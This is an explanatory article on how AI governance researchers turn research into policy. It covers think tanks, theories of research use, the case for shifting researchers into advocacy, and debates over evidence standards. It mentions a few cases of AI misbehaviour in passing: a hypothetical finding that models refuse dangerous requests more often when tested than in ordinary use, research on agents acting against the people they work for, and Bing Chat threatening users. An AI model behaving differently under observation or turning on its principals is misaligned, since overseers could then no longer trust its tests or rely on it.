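# Turning AI Governance Research into Policy: How Policy-Engagement Researchers Work and How Their Success Is Judged

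## What policy-engagement researchers do and how the work differs from academic research

Policy-engagement researchers study public problems mainly for decision-makers, and they work with them directly. These decision-makers are the legislators, officials, regulators and advisers who can change a law, rule, budget or programme, and the staff who prepare such changes. Researchers who work on artificial intelligence (AI) belong to the young field of AI governance, which deals with the laws, standards and company practices that steer how people build and use AI systems. The field was still fairly niche in 2019, according to *AI policy and strategy research*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The field's questions now include how governments should regulate the most capable models and which tests a developer should have to run before releasing one.

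Policy-engagement researchers present findings differently from academics. Suppose a team finds that an AI model refuses dangerous requests more often during safety tests than in ordinary use. In a journal article, the team would report how many models it tested, the size of the gap, the margin of error and which rival explanations the experiments ruled out. It would also compare the result with earlier studies and discuss limitations and further work. For a ministry drafting rules on AI testing, the same team might write two pages that begin with the ministry's decision about whether to accept a developer's test results as proof of safety. The team would recommend an answer, estimate what it would cost and who would carry it out, and tell the official plainly how likely the finding is to hold up. It would put the statistics in an annex or explain them by phone.

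The advice also changes from one office to the next. *Takeaways on US policy careers (part 1)* gives the example of someone seeking money for interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. They should probably present the same research differently to the National Science Foundation and to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, adjusting how much they stress its relevance to algorithmic bias and to robustness.

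### Where they work

The best-known employers are think tanks, organisations outside government that produce research and advice on policy. 80,000 Hours names the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which analyses AI and national security; the much larger RAND Corporation; and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which advises the British government on extreme risks. It classes others as research nonprofits, including Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts trends in AI development, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The distinction between the two categories is loose. 80,000 Hours also has an interest in which organisations it lists, because they include its main funder, as its guide discloses.

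Organisations that employ policy-engagement researchers can be small. GovAI had about 15 full-time researchers and planned to pass 25 within a year or two, according to its 2025 job advertisement *Research Manager*. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) announced a larger presence in Washington and new work meant to be useful to decision-makers.

University policy centres do similar work from inside academia. Oxford Martin School's *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* describes six small briefings held at the same time in a room off Westminster Hall. Parliamentarians and their staff dropped in on the briefings, which covered topics from AI sovereignty to prescribing errors in hospitals and clinics. Umeå University in Sweden and the Mila institute in Quebec run a joint network on AI policy research. Digital Watch's *WS #288 An AI Policy Research Roadmap for Evidence-Based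 AI Policy* records the launch of the network's plan for bringing AI research and policy closer together.

Governments also employ researchers. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates advanced models for national-security risks and develops standards for measuring what they can do. AI companies hire governance researchers too. 80,000 Hours warns that these jobs may give researchers real influence over how a company handles risk, but that the researchers may also be helping the company build more capable systems.

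### How the week divides

There seems to be no survey of how AI policy researchers spend their time, so this section relies on job descriptions and personal accounts. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Policy Researcher (UK Public Policy)* (2025) describes a post at a London research institute that works on AI and society. The researcher reads legislation, white papers, academic literature and official data, and drafts reports, policy briefs and responses to government consultations. They also monitor AI and policy news every day, follow parliamentary debates, organise workshops, attend roundtables with policymakers, and check every factual statement in every document. The description does not list hours for any of these tasks.

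In a thread that Luise started on the Effective Altruism Forum, an AI governance researcher guessed that 30% of the time goes to reading draft or upcoming governance changes, 50% to talking to end users or drawing on experience to spot problems, and 20% to writing up the results for legislators or the organisations affected. This is one person's guess, and that person described the job as almost entirely "front-end". A colleague who forecasts computing power would surely divide the time differently.

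*Career advice for policy researchers*, written by a defence analyst at RAND about think tanks in general, describes the same loss of time for research and writing. Events, fundraising, management and outside contacts all take time, and senior staff who are swamped by them become bottlenecks because junior colleagues wait for their text or comments. The analyst recommends blocking out time for long pieces of writing and protecting it. Academics have competing duties too. Smart Thinking's *Roles in the policy sector*, a British guide, notes that universities expect their researchers to teach, while think-tank researchers take on fundraising, events and networking.

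### Academic and policy-engagement research compared

| | Academic research | Policy-engagement research |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | Usually the researcher, within the debates of a discipline | Often a funder, a sponsor or a pending decision |
| Reader | Other specialists | A particular decision-maker, or that person's staff |
| Time allowed | Often years, plus journal review | Often months, with the decision date as the limit |
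| Length | An article or book, with methods and literature in full | Whatever the reader will use, from two pages to a long report |
| Quality check | Peer review through a journal or publisher | Colleagues and outside experts whom the organisation chooses |
| Treatment of uncertainty | States the limits and calls for more research | States the limits and usually still recommends something |
| Authorship and credit | Named authors, with weight on first authorship | Team effort, with weight on effect |
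| What counts as finished | Publication | The decision-maker has the work, in usable form, before deciding |

The table is a simplification, and the best evidence for it comes from another field. For *Credibility in Policy Expertise*, Williams (2021) interviewed 75 people at four university departments, four think tanks and four government agencies working on international development in Britain, Australia and the United States. She also reviewed about ten years of the organisations' publications and institutional documents. Her interviewees distinguished academic from policy work in four ways, which she calls distances. They described policy work as interdisciplinary, easy to digest, quick to produce and made for a market, while academic work kept to one discipline, was complex, took a long time and had no paying customer in view.

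Williams argues that people draw these contrasts partly to win credibility, stressing rigour to one audience and speed to another. But she also finds that the work itself has to change, and that simpler and faster products are the ones that get into policy.

Writing for policy readers narrows a researcher's choice to questions that somebody can act on, though it does not oblige the researcher to take orders. One academic distinguished questions that matter in themselves from those that matter "from a policy perspective". Interviewees across all the organisations thought that funders shaped commissioned work more directly than academic research, and they described strategies for protecting their independence.

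The RAND analyst advises choosing one audience or a few for each product, never all of them. On Think Tanks, a site about the think-tank trade, observes that the academic system already communicates well with other academics, using language they understand and journals and conferences that reach them directly. Ministers and journalists are not part of that audience.

Policy researchers and academics are both short of time. One think-tank researcher told Williams that thorough research would take at least three years, but the actual allowance was nine months. Think-tank and government staff tended to picture academics with ample time for meticulous work, but the academics she interviewed described chasing grants, assembling research consortia and rushing to publish. The two groups differ in who sets the deadline. A journal will still take a good article months later, but a brief is useless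 to a committee that has already voted. *Career advice for policy researchers* lists missing the decision as a very common way for think-tank research to fail, and attributes this to slow publication procedures, sponsors who take long to reply, and secrecy rules.

The length of policy work depends on the reader. Decision-makers may want a two-page note, slides, a video or a conversation, and research in the wrong format can fail even when it is accurate and clear. Still, the analyst regards the full analytic report as a policy researcher's main product, and a short document often introduces a longer one.

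Policy work has no single equivalent of peer review. The Ada Lovelace Institute makes its researcher responsible for factual accuracy and internal proofreading. The RAND analyst, who also edits reports freelance, sees a large gap in quality between papers read by one or two polite reviewers and papers checked line by line by three or more specialists. Review can therefore be as demanding as a journal's or almost absent, and an outsider often cannot tell which from the finished paper.

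The row on uncertainty rests on the thinnest evidence. Williams's interviewees set the complex analysis of the scientist against the compelling narratives that decision-makers prefer. The RAND analyst goes further and thinks researchers overvalue neutral assessments when policymakers want specific recommendations or even draft legislative language. A deadline does force a choice: in the invented case above, the ministry will either accept developers' test results or refuse them, and "more research is needed" amounts to leaving the draft as it stands. The danger is just as plain. A recommendation travels more easily than the doubts that came with it. (Whether a researcher should recommend one option at all, or lay out several, is a dispute of its own.)

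The analyst reports that think tanks judge their researchers more on impact than on the number of first-author papers, and that this impact tends to come from groups.

An example of the last row comes from defence rather than AI. A researcher wrote an assessment of US-China military competition for a senior Pentagon official, who found it useful but rather hard to read. By academic standards the work was done, but the researcher brought in a graphic designer and produced a second version, which staff in the Pentagon and Congress were soon reading and passing around.

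### People who do both

Many researchers do both policy-engagement and academic work. Another job advertisement, GovAI's *Research Fellow*, says that fellows may produce policy memos, blog posts, academic publications or strategic advice, and that current fellows have published in leading journals and advised policymakers. A director of a university-affiliated think tank told Williams about a book that had to pass a publisher's formal peer review and also suit practitioners. Other researchers move between the two kinds of work over a career. In *FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy Careers*, Brundage (2024) describes a career that has included OpenAI, two universities, the US Department of Energy and several think tanks. Smart Thinking says that most people stick to one channel, but Williams heard numerous accounts of people crossing over. Her sample came from organisations chosen for their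 policy research, so it may well over-represent people who do.

Combining academic research with policy engagement has drawbacks. One academic told Williams that ties with practitioners were critical to the research but also made the academic's own thinking too narrow. Money and staff are also constraints. A writer for On Think Tanks, who insists that academic and policy goals are compatible, has seen research projects worth millions of pounds with only one communications specialist, sometimes part-time.

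### What governments do with research

Carol Weiss, an American scholar whose work in the 1970s still shapes this subject, distinguished several ways in which governments use research. In instrumental use, the kind most people imagine, a decision-maker relies on a finding to decide something. For example, a ministry reads in a paper that models behave differently under test and requires checks after release. In conceptual use, research changes how people understand a problem, without necessarily leading to a particular clause. Officials who had thought of safety testing as a matter of running enough tests start to ask whether the tests resemble ordinary use. Tactical use, in the broad sense, covers two things that Weiss kept apart. In her "political model", people use research to defend a position they already hold, as when a minister who never wanted the rule quotes the paper's section on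 limitations. In her "tactical model", they use research to delay a decision, as when the ministry commissions another study.

These can look the same from outside because any of them might lead to a citation in an official document. This is one reason success is hard to judge.

They also undermine the simplest account of how research affects policy, in which researchers establish a fact and pass it to officials, who then improve the policy. Christina Boswell and Katherine Smith, in Social Science Space's *What is The Relationship Between Research and Policy?* (2018), argue that British schemes for rewarding universities' influence on policy are based on this account, although scholars of policy have questioned it for decades. Officials work under political pressure, use some findings and ignore others, and rarely change their minds because of a single study. They seldom look for the best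 evidence and then adjust the policy to fit it. Boswell and Smith describe four families of theory, the first of which keeps part of the simple account.

Theories in that family hold that knowledge does shape policy. The more careful version is Weiss's idea of enlightenment, in which many studies by many people slowly change how officials frame a problem. If this is right, it makes little sense to reward one author for one finding, and more sense to support shared research agendas.

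A second family holds the reverse, that politics shapes knowledge. Political agendas determine which research gets taken up, and researchers may change their questions to fit those agendas. On this reading, the team with the awkward finding about safety tests was heard because the minister already wanted a stricter rule. Boswell and Smith conclude that researchers should not be rewarded for such "impact", since they did not produce it.

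Co-production, an idea from science and technology studies, holds that research and government shape each other. For example, researchers devise a test for dangerous capabilities, and a regulator writes it into a rule. Companies then build their models with the test in mind, and the test comes to partly define what counts as "dangerous". The research has then changed part of what it described. That change may be harmful, so influence is not good in itself.

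The fourth family treats science and politics as autonomous spheres, neither of which can directly change the other. Science is about whether claims are true, while politics is about power and decisions that bind everyone. Politicians pick up a finding when it has political meaning, and its scientific quality is at best secondary.

Boswell and Smith wrote about social science in general, and no experiment shows which of these theories is right. For AI policy, the theories are most useful as rival explanations. When an organisation reports that its paper led to a new rule, a reader can draw on the enlightenment account to ask who else had been making the same point for years, and on the political account to ask what the minister wanted beforehand.

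### When and where research can enter

In the 1980s, the American political scientist John Kingdon developed a theory of timing in policy. He argued that three streams run through government more or less independently: problems that attract attention, proposals that specialists have worked out, and the political mood, including elections and changes of personnel. Occasionally the three meet, as when a disaster makes a problem urgent, a workable proposal is ready, and politicians are willing to act. Kingdon called this a policy window. It may close within months, as attention moves on or the people in office change.

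If Kingdon is right, researchers must do much of the work before anybody asks for it. *Investing in Ideas Influencing Policy* (2023), the American Enterprise Institute's guide to think-tank effectiveness, treats "seizing the moment" as a separate stage of the job, in which researchers notice that a window has opened and act on it with older findings as well as new ones. 80,000 Hours' account of CSET follows this pattern. The centre began studying export controls on AI hardware, data protection and cybersecurity in 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about AI. When the technology sped up and the government needed expertise, CSET's researchers were ready to testify to Congress, and its founding director went on to advise the president on technology and national security.

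The story fits Kingdon's account well and shows access to policymakers, but it does not establish that export controls would have looked different without CSET. It also comes from a guide that encourages readers to enter the field. Policy windows are much easier to recognise afterwards, and a researcher deciding today what to prepare cannot know which problem will be urgent in two years. The same guide reports experts' warnings that a lot of AI governance research may prove useless.

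Where researchers can contribute depends on what the government is making. A bill is a proposed law, and legislators control it. In the US Congress, members and their staff draft it, committees may hold hearings and amend it, and both chambers must pass the same text. Researchers can advise staff during drafting, testify at a hearing, or suggest wording for an amendment. Most bills fail, so good advice often never becomes law.

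An agency rule fills in the details of an existing law and can go only as far as that law allows. US agencies normally publish a draft, invite public comments for a fixed period and respond to the significant ones before issuing the final version. Anyone can use this process to put an argument on the official record, even without contacts in Washington. The argument has to concern something the agency has the power to do, since the agency cannot change the law itself.

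A government strategy, such as the White House's 2023 national plan for AI research and development, sets priorities and assigns tasks to departments. Strategies seldom bind companies, and the next administration can drop them, but they can direct money and staff. The officials drafting them are often still looking for ideas, and researchers may contribute by answering a formal request for information or just by talking to those officials. Knowing who the officials are and what is politically possible at a given moment is part of what 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* calls institutional knowledge, most of which people learn on the job.

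Some texts fit none of these descriptions. The European Union's AI Act is a statute, but a separate code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under it. Outside experts helped to run the drafting of the code. According to GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, GovAI staff served as vice-chairs of the working group on risk management. These researchers worked on the text of the code well after legislators had voted on the Act.

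## Choosing a question that a decision-maker can act on

A researcher who hopes to influence a bill, an agency rule or a code of practice needs a question whose answer could change the text. One way to find such a question is to work backwards from a decision, in five steps:

1. Name the decision. AI safety is a subject. Whether to exempt small developers from a testing rule is a decision.
2. Find out who makes it, including the staff who write the first draft and anyone who can block it.
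3. Find out when they will make it, and count back from the day the draft stops changing, which usually comes well before the announcement.
4. Ask what they lack. It might be a fact, an estimate, a comparison of options or a usable piece of text.
5. Write down what they could do differently for each answer the research might give. If every plausible answer leads to the same action, choose another question.

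The fifth step probably rules out the most projects. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *A lot of EA-orientated research doesn't seem sufficiently focused on impact* similarly argues that researchers should probably drop a project if they cannot explain why someone would read the result and then act differently. The author named no projects that fail this test, to avoid antagonising anyone, and readers complained that this left them with nothing to check. The test is therefore a rule of thumb, without evidence on how well it identifies projects that will succeed.

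Finding out who decides also means finding out what they read. An AI governance practitioner who replied to the essay estimated that almost none of the decision-makers they dealt with read academic research. The decision-makers relied on staff, consultants, newsletters and firms that summarise research for them. The practitioner said law was a partial exception. University incentives can favour academic audiences instead. The practitioner once missed a chance to present doctoral research to government officials because the university's travel fund did not count the event as an academic conference, although it had paid for a poster at a 35-person conference a year earlier.

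### One question, worked through

One question that would suit a journal is how well training compute predicts what an AI model can do. Training compute is the number of calculations used to build a model. Developers know this number early, which makes it a convenient way to decide which models need oversight.

Suppose a new law requires developers of the most capable models to test them for dangerous abilities, and leaves a regulator to define "most capable". The regulator's draft rule covers any model trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. The regulator must decide whether to keep that threshold, change it or add a second criterion. The head of the regulator will sign the rule, but four officials are writing it, and the legal team can remove anything the law doesn't allow. The draft goes to the lawyers in March, so a paper published in May would be too late.

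The researcher phones the drafting team to ask what information it lacks. The team knows roughly how much compute went into past models, but not how many dangerous models would fall below the compute threshold. It also worries about small models that can do what only large ones could a few years ago.

The researcher can now ask two narrower questions. Of the models released in the past two years that showed dangerous abilities in tests, how many would the draft rule have missed? Would a second trigger, based on test results, have caught them without also covering many harmless models? If the rule would have missed almost none, the officials can keep it. If it would have missed many and the test results distinguish them from harmless models, the officials can add the trigger. If the test results don't distinguish them, the officials can lower the rule's threshold or commit to an early review.

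The researcher might also learn from the phone call that the law makes compute the only measure, so the regulator has no power to add another trigger. The researcher would then have to study where to set the compute threshold, or take the broader finding to the legislature.

The narrower question leaves out why compute and ability don't always match. Journal editors would be most interested in that explanation, and it may matter more in five years than this rule does. However, a team with enough time could use the same data to write two pages for March and a journal article afterwards.

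### Answering a request or preparing for one

An official who asks for help has already settled several of these steps. The researcher knows what the decision is, who will make it and when, and that someone wants the answer. But the official has also framed the question, perhaps badly, and a two-week deadline leaves little time to learn anything new. Answering requests well therefore depends on earlier work that nobody requested.

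CSET's researchers began working on export controls for AI hardware in 2019. Their question concerned what American firms may sell abroad, a decision that the US government had the power to make but had set no date for. The United States put broad controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, so the researchers had about three years to gain expertise they could not have built during a consultation period. According to 80,000 Hours, major news coverage of the need for AI regulation cited their reports.

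People remember CSET because the topic came up. In a hypothetical example, a centre assigns two researchers to each of five topics for two years, and only one topic reaches a decision. The centre spends twenty researcher-years on work that would have taken four if it had guessed the right topic, and the eight people on the other topics could have spent those years answering live requests. Any centre that prepares early spends some extra researcher time in this way. 80,000 Hours also notes that even after a policy passes, it can be hard to tell whether it was good overall.

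Researchers can limit what they lose from a wrong guess. The essay on impact advises long-range researchers to prefer topics likely to become mainstream, since officials may then consult those who already specialize in them. Data and methods relevant to several possible decisions should also keep their value better than a detailed plan for one.

The essay and the practitioner's reply to it differ on how complete a proposal should be before a government needs it. The essay treats it as a bad sign that, when ChatGPT came out, years of funding had produced few if any AI proposals that were ready for governments to adopt. The practitioner doubted that such proposals exist at all, because a workable policy depends on too many circumstances. On that view, researchers should prepare components of proposals and expect to combine them once they know the country, the agency and the law.

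Someone also has to deliver the work when an opportunity arises. In *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026), the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, describes trying to use the attention that followed Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. The author admits that CeSIA made mistakes and was too slow, and now advises having the analysis and relationships ready before such an event.

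### Green-Lowe's case for moving people into advocacy

Jason Green-Lowe thinks the field already has much more research than anyone is delivering. He led the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small group that promoted AI safety legislation in Washington, and made his case in seven posts titled *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025). He ranks work by how directly it could change AI developers' incentives.

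| Level | Kind of work | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Changing the rules | Passing a law, issuing a regulation, deciding a court case, writing an industry standard |
| 1 | Persuading the people who change them | Meeting officials, suggesting questions for a hearing, filing lawsuits, organising boycotts |
| 2 | Preparing what the persuaders need | Drafting a bill or a treaty, polling, surveying existing laws |
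| 3 | Commenting on a proposal, or suggesting one | Arguing over where to set a compute threshold, explaining why governments should monitor compute |
| 4 | Theorising | Cataloguing the risks of open models, predicting AI's effect on productivity |

The question about the draft threshold is at level 3. It would move to level 2 if the researcher also drafted the clause.

Green-Lowe objects that work at levels 3 and 4 affects policy only after several further steps, any of which can fail. A theoretical paper helps only if somebody uses it to improve a proposal, somebody else drafts the text, an advocate presents it and a politician acts. He cites a 73-page RAND report on whether AI could cause human extinction. He considers it excellent as academic work, but its recommendations are mostly for further research, and he found nothing in it that a particular official could act on.

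Green-Lowe then used organisations' websites and LinkedIn to estimate that the United States had 202.5 full-time-equivalent AI governance researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. Some researchers also brief officials, but he thinks this changes little. If 200 researchers each spent a tenth of their time on advocacy, and were half as effective per hour as professional advocates, they would add the equivalent of ten advocates, leaving about 180 researchers to 65 advocates.

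He compares the field to a building site. Among a thousand builders, one surveyor is well worth having, because good plans help all of them. On a site with two people, both should be building. Green-Lowe makes the argument in words, but it fits a small formula. Let A be the number of advocates, R the number of researchers, and r the fraction by which each researcher raises every advocate's output. Total output is then:

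A × (1 + rR)

Suppose each researcher raises every advocate's output by a fraction r. With A advocates and R researchers, one more advocate adds 1 + rR units of output, and one more researcher adds rA. If r is 1% (an invented figure), then on Green-Lowe's numbers the next advocate adds about 3 units and the next researcher about 0.56. The next advocate adds more here whatever the value of r, because researchers outnumber advocates. With 1,000 advocates and one researcher, the next researcher adds more if r exceeds about 0.1%.

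His meetings in Congress also convinced him that officials mostly lack information that researchers already have. In December 2024, he met at least five offices that had not realised that existing whistleblower laws do not cover AI developers. The following April, the director of a legislator's district office asked him for something to explain what a data centre is.

Green-Lowe concludes that as many academic researchers as possible should become advocates. He says those who stay in research should move their next paper at least one level closer to government, then spend 5% of the time it took (eight hours for a four-week paper) getting it to someone with authority. He also thinks they can't wait. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, the fourth post, he estimates that a bill introduced in May 2025 with massive support might lead to working regulations by October 2027, but that building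 the support first could delay them until 2030.

The count is approximate, despite its decimals. Green-Lowe sorted people by job title and snap judgements. He did not publish his list, partly because some organisations prefer a low profile, though he offered to consider showing it to people with a good reason. He left out CAIP's own ten staff, whom he expected to lose their jobs, and Epoch AI's 22, whose forecasting he wasn't sure counted as governance research. Counting CAIP's staff as advocates lowers the ratio to about 3.1, and also counting Epoch's as researchers raises it to 3.4, so researchers still outnumber advocates by more than three to one. The distinction between the two jobs is less reliable, because a "policy analyst" who spends half the week with congressional staff could easily be counted as a researcher.

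He also had a stake in the answer, since most institutional donors in AI safety had turned CAIP down and the series opened with an appeal for money. The head of CeSIA, who also discloses an interest, repeats the 3.6 figure without a new count and suggests one advocate per researcher, or even three.

### Replies to Green-Lowe

Green-Lowe has also described the value of the field's work as roughly the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy. Unlike in the formula above, where advocacy always does good, more powerful advocacy here makes the outcome worse if an idea is bad enough to have negative quality.

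*AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* argues that governments can easily regulate AI for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, and that the resulting rules may make it harder to pass rules that would prevent one. Warnings about a dangerous technology may also tempt governments to race for it. According to the head of CeSIA, the American policy writer Dean Ball expects a bias towards action to lock in bad rules and considers light regulation safer.

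President Biden's executive order on AI may be a case of advocacy backfiring. One reader of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* argued that advocates took technocratic proposals to the administration in power, and that Republicans turned against a fairly neutral cause just because the administration adopted some of them. Another reader doubted that the opposition would last. Green-Lowe agreed that pushing for the order was careless, but concluded that advocates should find supporters in both parties first.

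In response to the worry about cost, he estimates that CAIP's proposals would cost about $60 million a year for the government and $1 billion for the industry. He calculates that a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths would be worth $1 trillion, at a conservative $1 million per life. But this calculation includes only the cost of complying, while the critics fear rules that increase the danger or block better rules. How much weight to give that fear depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is. The head of CeSIA accepts this, and argues that if the chance of an AI takeover is about even, the risk of doing nothing is much greater than the risk of locking in a flawed rule.

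Early conceptual work also has a better record than the levels imply. Someone had to think of monitoring compute before anyone could draft a bill on it. CSET's early research would also have scored badly. Green-Lowe accepts that a new field needs abstract research, but he says that AI governance has largely done it and now has a long list of "orphaned" policy ideas that nobody is promoting. He may well be right about those ideas, but the list can't show whether the field will have what it needs for problems that appear in 2028.

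Advocates also need evidence that officials will believe. The head of CeSIA, who mostly sides with Green-Lowe, uses research on "agentic misalignment", in which AI agents act against the people they work for, in every presentation to policymakers. This research would rank low on Green-Lowe's scale because it demonstrates a danger without offering a draft law, yet an advocate finds it indispensable. The head of CeSIA also reports that the organisation gets into technical and diplomatic meetings partly because people see it as serious, and that groups known purely for advocacy can get only so far in international institutions. The head of CeSIA therefore proposes that some organisations work inside those meetings and others outside.

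In that author's experience, policymakers seem to take an issue more seriously when several independent groups raise it. Although academics prize novelty, a question that another organisation has already answered may therefore be worth answering again, provided that the second team checks the result for itself.

Green-Lowe describes good advocates as extroverts who like meeting strangers and can quickly read their feelings, and he admits that few researchers are like this. He proposes training, and would also pay recruiters to find new people. His staffing ratio is a better argument for hiring new people than for moving researchers into advocacy.

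### What US cities did with tested policies

Evidence from outside AI gives some support to Green-Lowe's claim that better research is not what is missing. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised controlled trials that 30 US cities had run, mostly between 2015 and 2019. The cities worked with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which tries to improve public services through small changes in how governments communicate. In one trial, a city sent some people with overdue traffic fines its usual letter and others a simpler one, then compared how many paid within three months. Across the trials, the new versions raised the share of people who responded as the city wanted by an average of 1.9 percentage points, from about 15%.

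Starting in March 2021, the researchers spent a year asking all 67 departments involved what they had sent out since their trials. They counted a trial as adopted if the department had used one of the new versions at any point afterwards. Departments had adopted 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%.

Conditions favoured adoption. The departments had wanted the trials, their staff had helped design the letters, and the cities had dealt with legal and political objections beforehand. Yet the strength of the results made little difference to whether departments adopted a treatment. They adopted 30% of the treatments with a positive and statistically significant effect, and 25% of those with a negative effect. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17% in the bottom third of trials to 38% in the top third, but with so few trials this could be chance.

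Whether the city was sending the letter or email before the trial was a much better predictor of adoption. Departments adopted the tested version after 14 of the 21 trials (67%) that revised an existing communication, and after 6 of the 52 (12%) that introduced a new one. The researchers had asked 118 people to forecast the results, and the academics and staff of similar units among them expected a gap of 11 percentage points, when the actual gap was 55.

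Nobody assigned existing and new communications at random, so something else could have caused the gap. DellaVigna and colleagues found a similar gap for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send, so printing costs don't explain it. The gap also appeared within individual cities, which counts against the idea that better-run cities already had more letters. They could not rule out differences they could not measure, such as what officials believed beforehand.

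The researchers' preferred explanation is organisational inertia. If a letter already goes out every month, someone only has to change the wording. A new letter needs someone to set up the process again after the trial ends, and in most cases nobody did. Departments that failed to adopt a new communication sent nothing. City employees and other local policymakers told the researchers that priority from their leaders would help adoption most, and they rated stronger evidence among the least helpful options. Adopting every effective treatment would have improved outcomes by an average of 2.70 percentage points, but the cities achieved only 0.89.

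The employees' answers fit Green-Lowe's view that political attention is the scarce resource. But the gap between old and new letters also suggests that researchers can, without becoming advocates, look for questions whose answers fit into a procedure the government already runs. If the regulator with the draft compute threshold already receives safety test results from developers every year, a trigger based on those results should stand a better chance than one that requires a new register. If a new register is necessary, the researcher should find out who would run it, and with what budget, before recommending it.

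Letters about traffic fines are very different from AI regulation, and governments have far fewer established procedures for AI than for collecting debts. A researcher who always chose questions that fit easily into existing procedures would also miss anything that no government has started to regulate.

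## Relying on evidence before peer review

For a researcher working to a deadline, the best available evidence is often a preprint, a research paper made public before peer review. In peer review, a journal or conference asks other specialists to check a paper before publishing it. This can take six months to two years, according to *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025). That is too long for a regulator who must soon send a draft rule to lawyers.

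AI results also go out of date during peer review. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. METR (2026) noted in January that these "time horizons" had grown about sixfold in the nine months since its paper on the method. At that pace, the best models' time horizon would be more than three times the reported figure after six months of review, and about eleven times after a year. The method might still be sound, but the figure would mislead an official who wanted to know what current models can do.

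### How common preprints are

Suh and colleagues searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for papers from 2015 to 2024 with the keywords "AI" and "policy". They then counted how many cited at least one preprint on arXiv, the server where AI researchers usually post their papers.

| Share of papers citing an arXiv preprint | 2015 | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
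| United States | 2.8% | 8.1% | 31.4% | 28.5% | 43.6% | 50.4% | 37.8% |
| Europe | 4.8% | 6.0% | 15.8% | 22.0% | 31.3% | 40.9% | 38.4% |
| South Korea | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 24.7% | 41.3% | 44.9% | 42.2% |

The rise is large in all three places, but the study's explanation for it is weak. Suh and colleagues connect the American and European increases to the COVID-19 pandemic and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. However, the biggest American jump came in 2018, before either event, and the share fell in all three places in 2024. Suh and colleagues also ran no statistical tests. Their keyword search probably picked up many papers unrelated to government, because "policy" in AI research can also mean the rule by which a system chooses its actions.

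The study also contains an error that peer review is supposed to catch. The text gives Europe's share in 2024 as 48.1%, but the table lists 633 papers out of 1,647, which is 38.4%. Anyone who quoted the text to an official would have overstated Europe's share by almost ten percentage points.

These figures describe what academics cite, and officials may behave differently. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines the publication status of the science people cite in public comments, a setting closer to government.

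### How much evidence a rule needs

In 2024, seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, argued that "highly committal" AI policy should require a high standard of evidence for the risks it addresses. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a similar reason that year for vetoing SB 1047, an AI safety bill.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of evidence can stop governments from ever getting that evidence. Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can quickly spot an openly offensive sentence in a model's output, but not a subtle bias in how it describes different people. There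 is no data on a disaster that has never happened. Casper and colleagues point to the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches made it easier to neglect safety warnings before the tenth.

Casper and colleagues add that industries have long used calls for more proof to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They print his words beside a similar 2024 letter against the California bill and a 1990 paper against climate action, and invite readers to guess which is which. But a demand for proof is not always a delaying tactic. By 1965, researchers already had strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, and the industry was disputing it, whereas for some AI risks nobody has strong evidence yet.

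Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems (for example by banning a use), from process regulation, which limits how they do it (for example by making them register a model or report an accident). They accept that poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but think it is a reason to introduce process rules immediately, since those rules would supply the missing information. They list 15 measures, including registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had nine of these fully in place, and Britain and the United States had one each, a government AI institute.

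Bommasani and 19 other scholars published a fuller version of the case for evidence-based policy in *Science* in July 2025. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as evidence. In Stanford HAI's *Fostering Effective Policy for a Brave New AI World* (2025), Bommasani explains that public health policy typically relies on observation, while economic policy also accepts forecasts and theory. He wants a standard for AI that balances the two approaches.

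The *Science* paper acknowledges the danger of delay, using the same examples of tobacco and fossil fuels, and recommends that governments help produce the evidence by encouraging testing before release, requiring large developers to disclose their safety practices publicly, monitoring harms after release, and protecting researchers from legal action when they test models in good faith. It also calls for evidence of marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines. Where governments act against a danger directly, the paper recommends starting with measures that have good evidence behind them, such as improving software security, which also protects against human hackers.

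This overlaps with much of what Casper and colleagues proposed five months earlier. The *Science* paper also lists its authors' ties to companies, after Casper and colleagues had complained that five of the seventeen authors in 2024 left theirs out. The two groups still differ over compute thresholds. The *Science* paper warns against relying on training compute alone. Casper and colleagues defend using thresholds for process rules because they think the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork, a risk they call "practically negligible". They don't estimate the cost, though, and an outside risk assessment takes much more than filling in a form.

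Neither group has a full answer for possibly catastrophic dangers that researchers can't yet confirm, such as people losing control of an AI system. The *Science* paper suggests "if-then" protocols, in which a government decides beforehand how it will respond to a particular finding. People can agree on the response even if they disagree about when, or whether, the finding will arrive. But this works only if the finding comes before the harm, and the Challenger example suggests it might not.

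A researcher with a preprint can use the distinction between process and substantive rules when deciding what to recommend. One unreviewed experiment would rarely justify a substantive rule, such as banning a model, but it may justify a process rule, such as requiring developers to share their test results, because a regulator can drop that requirement later with little harm.

### What can stand in for journal review

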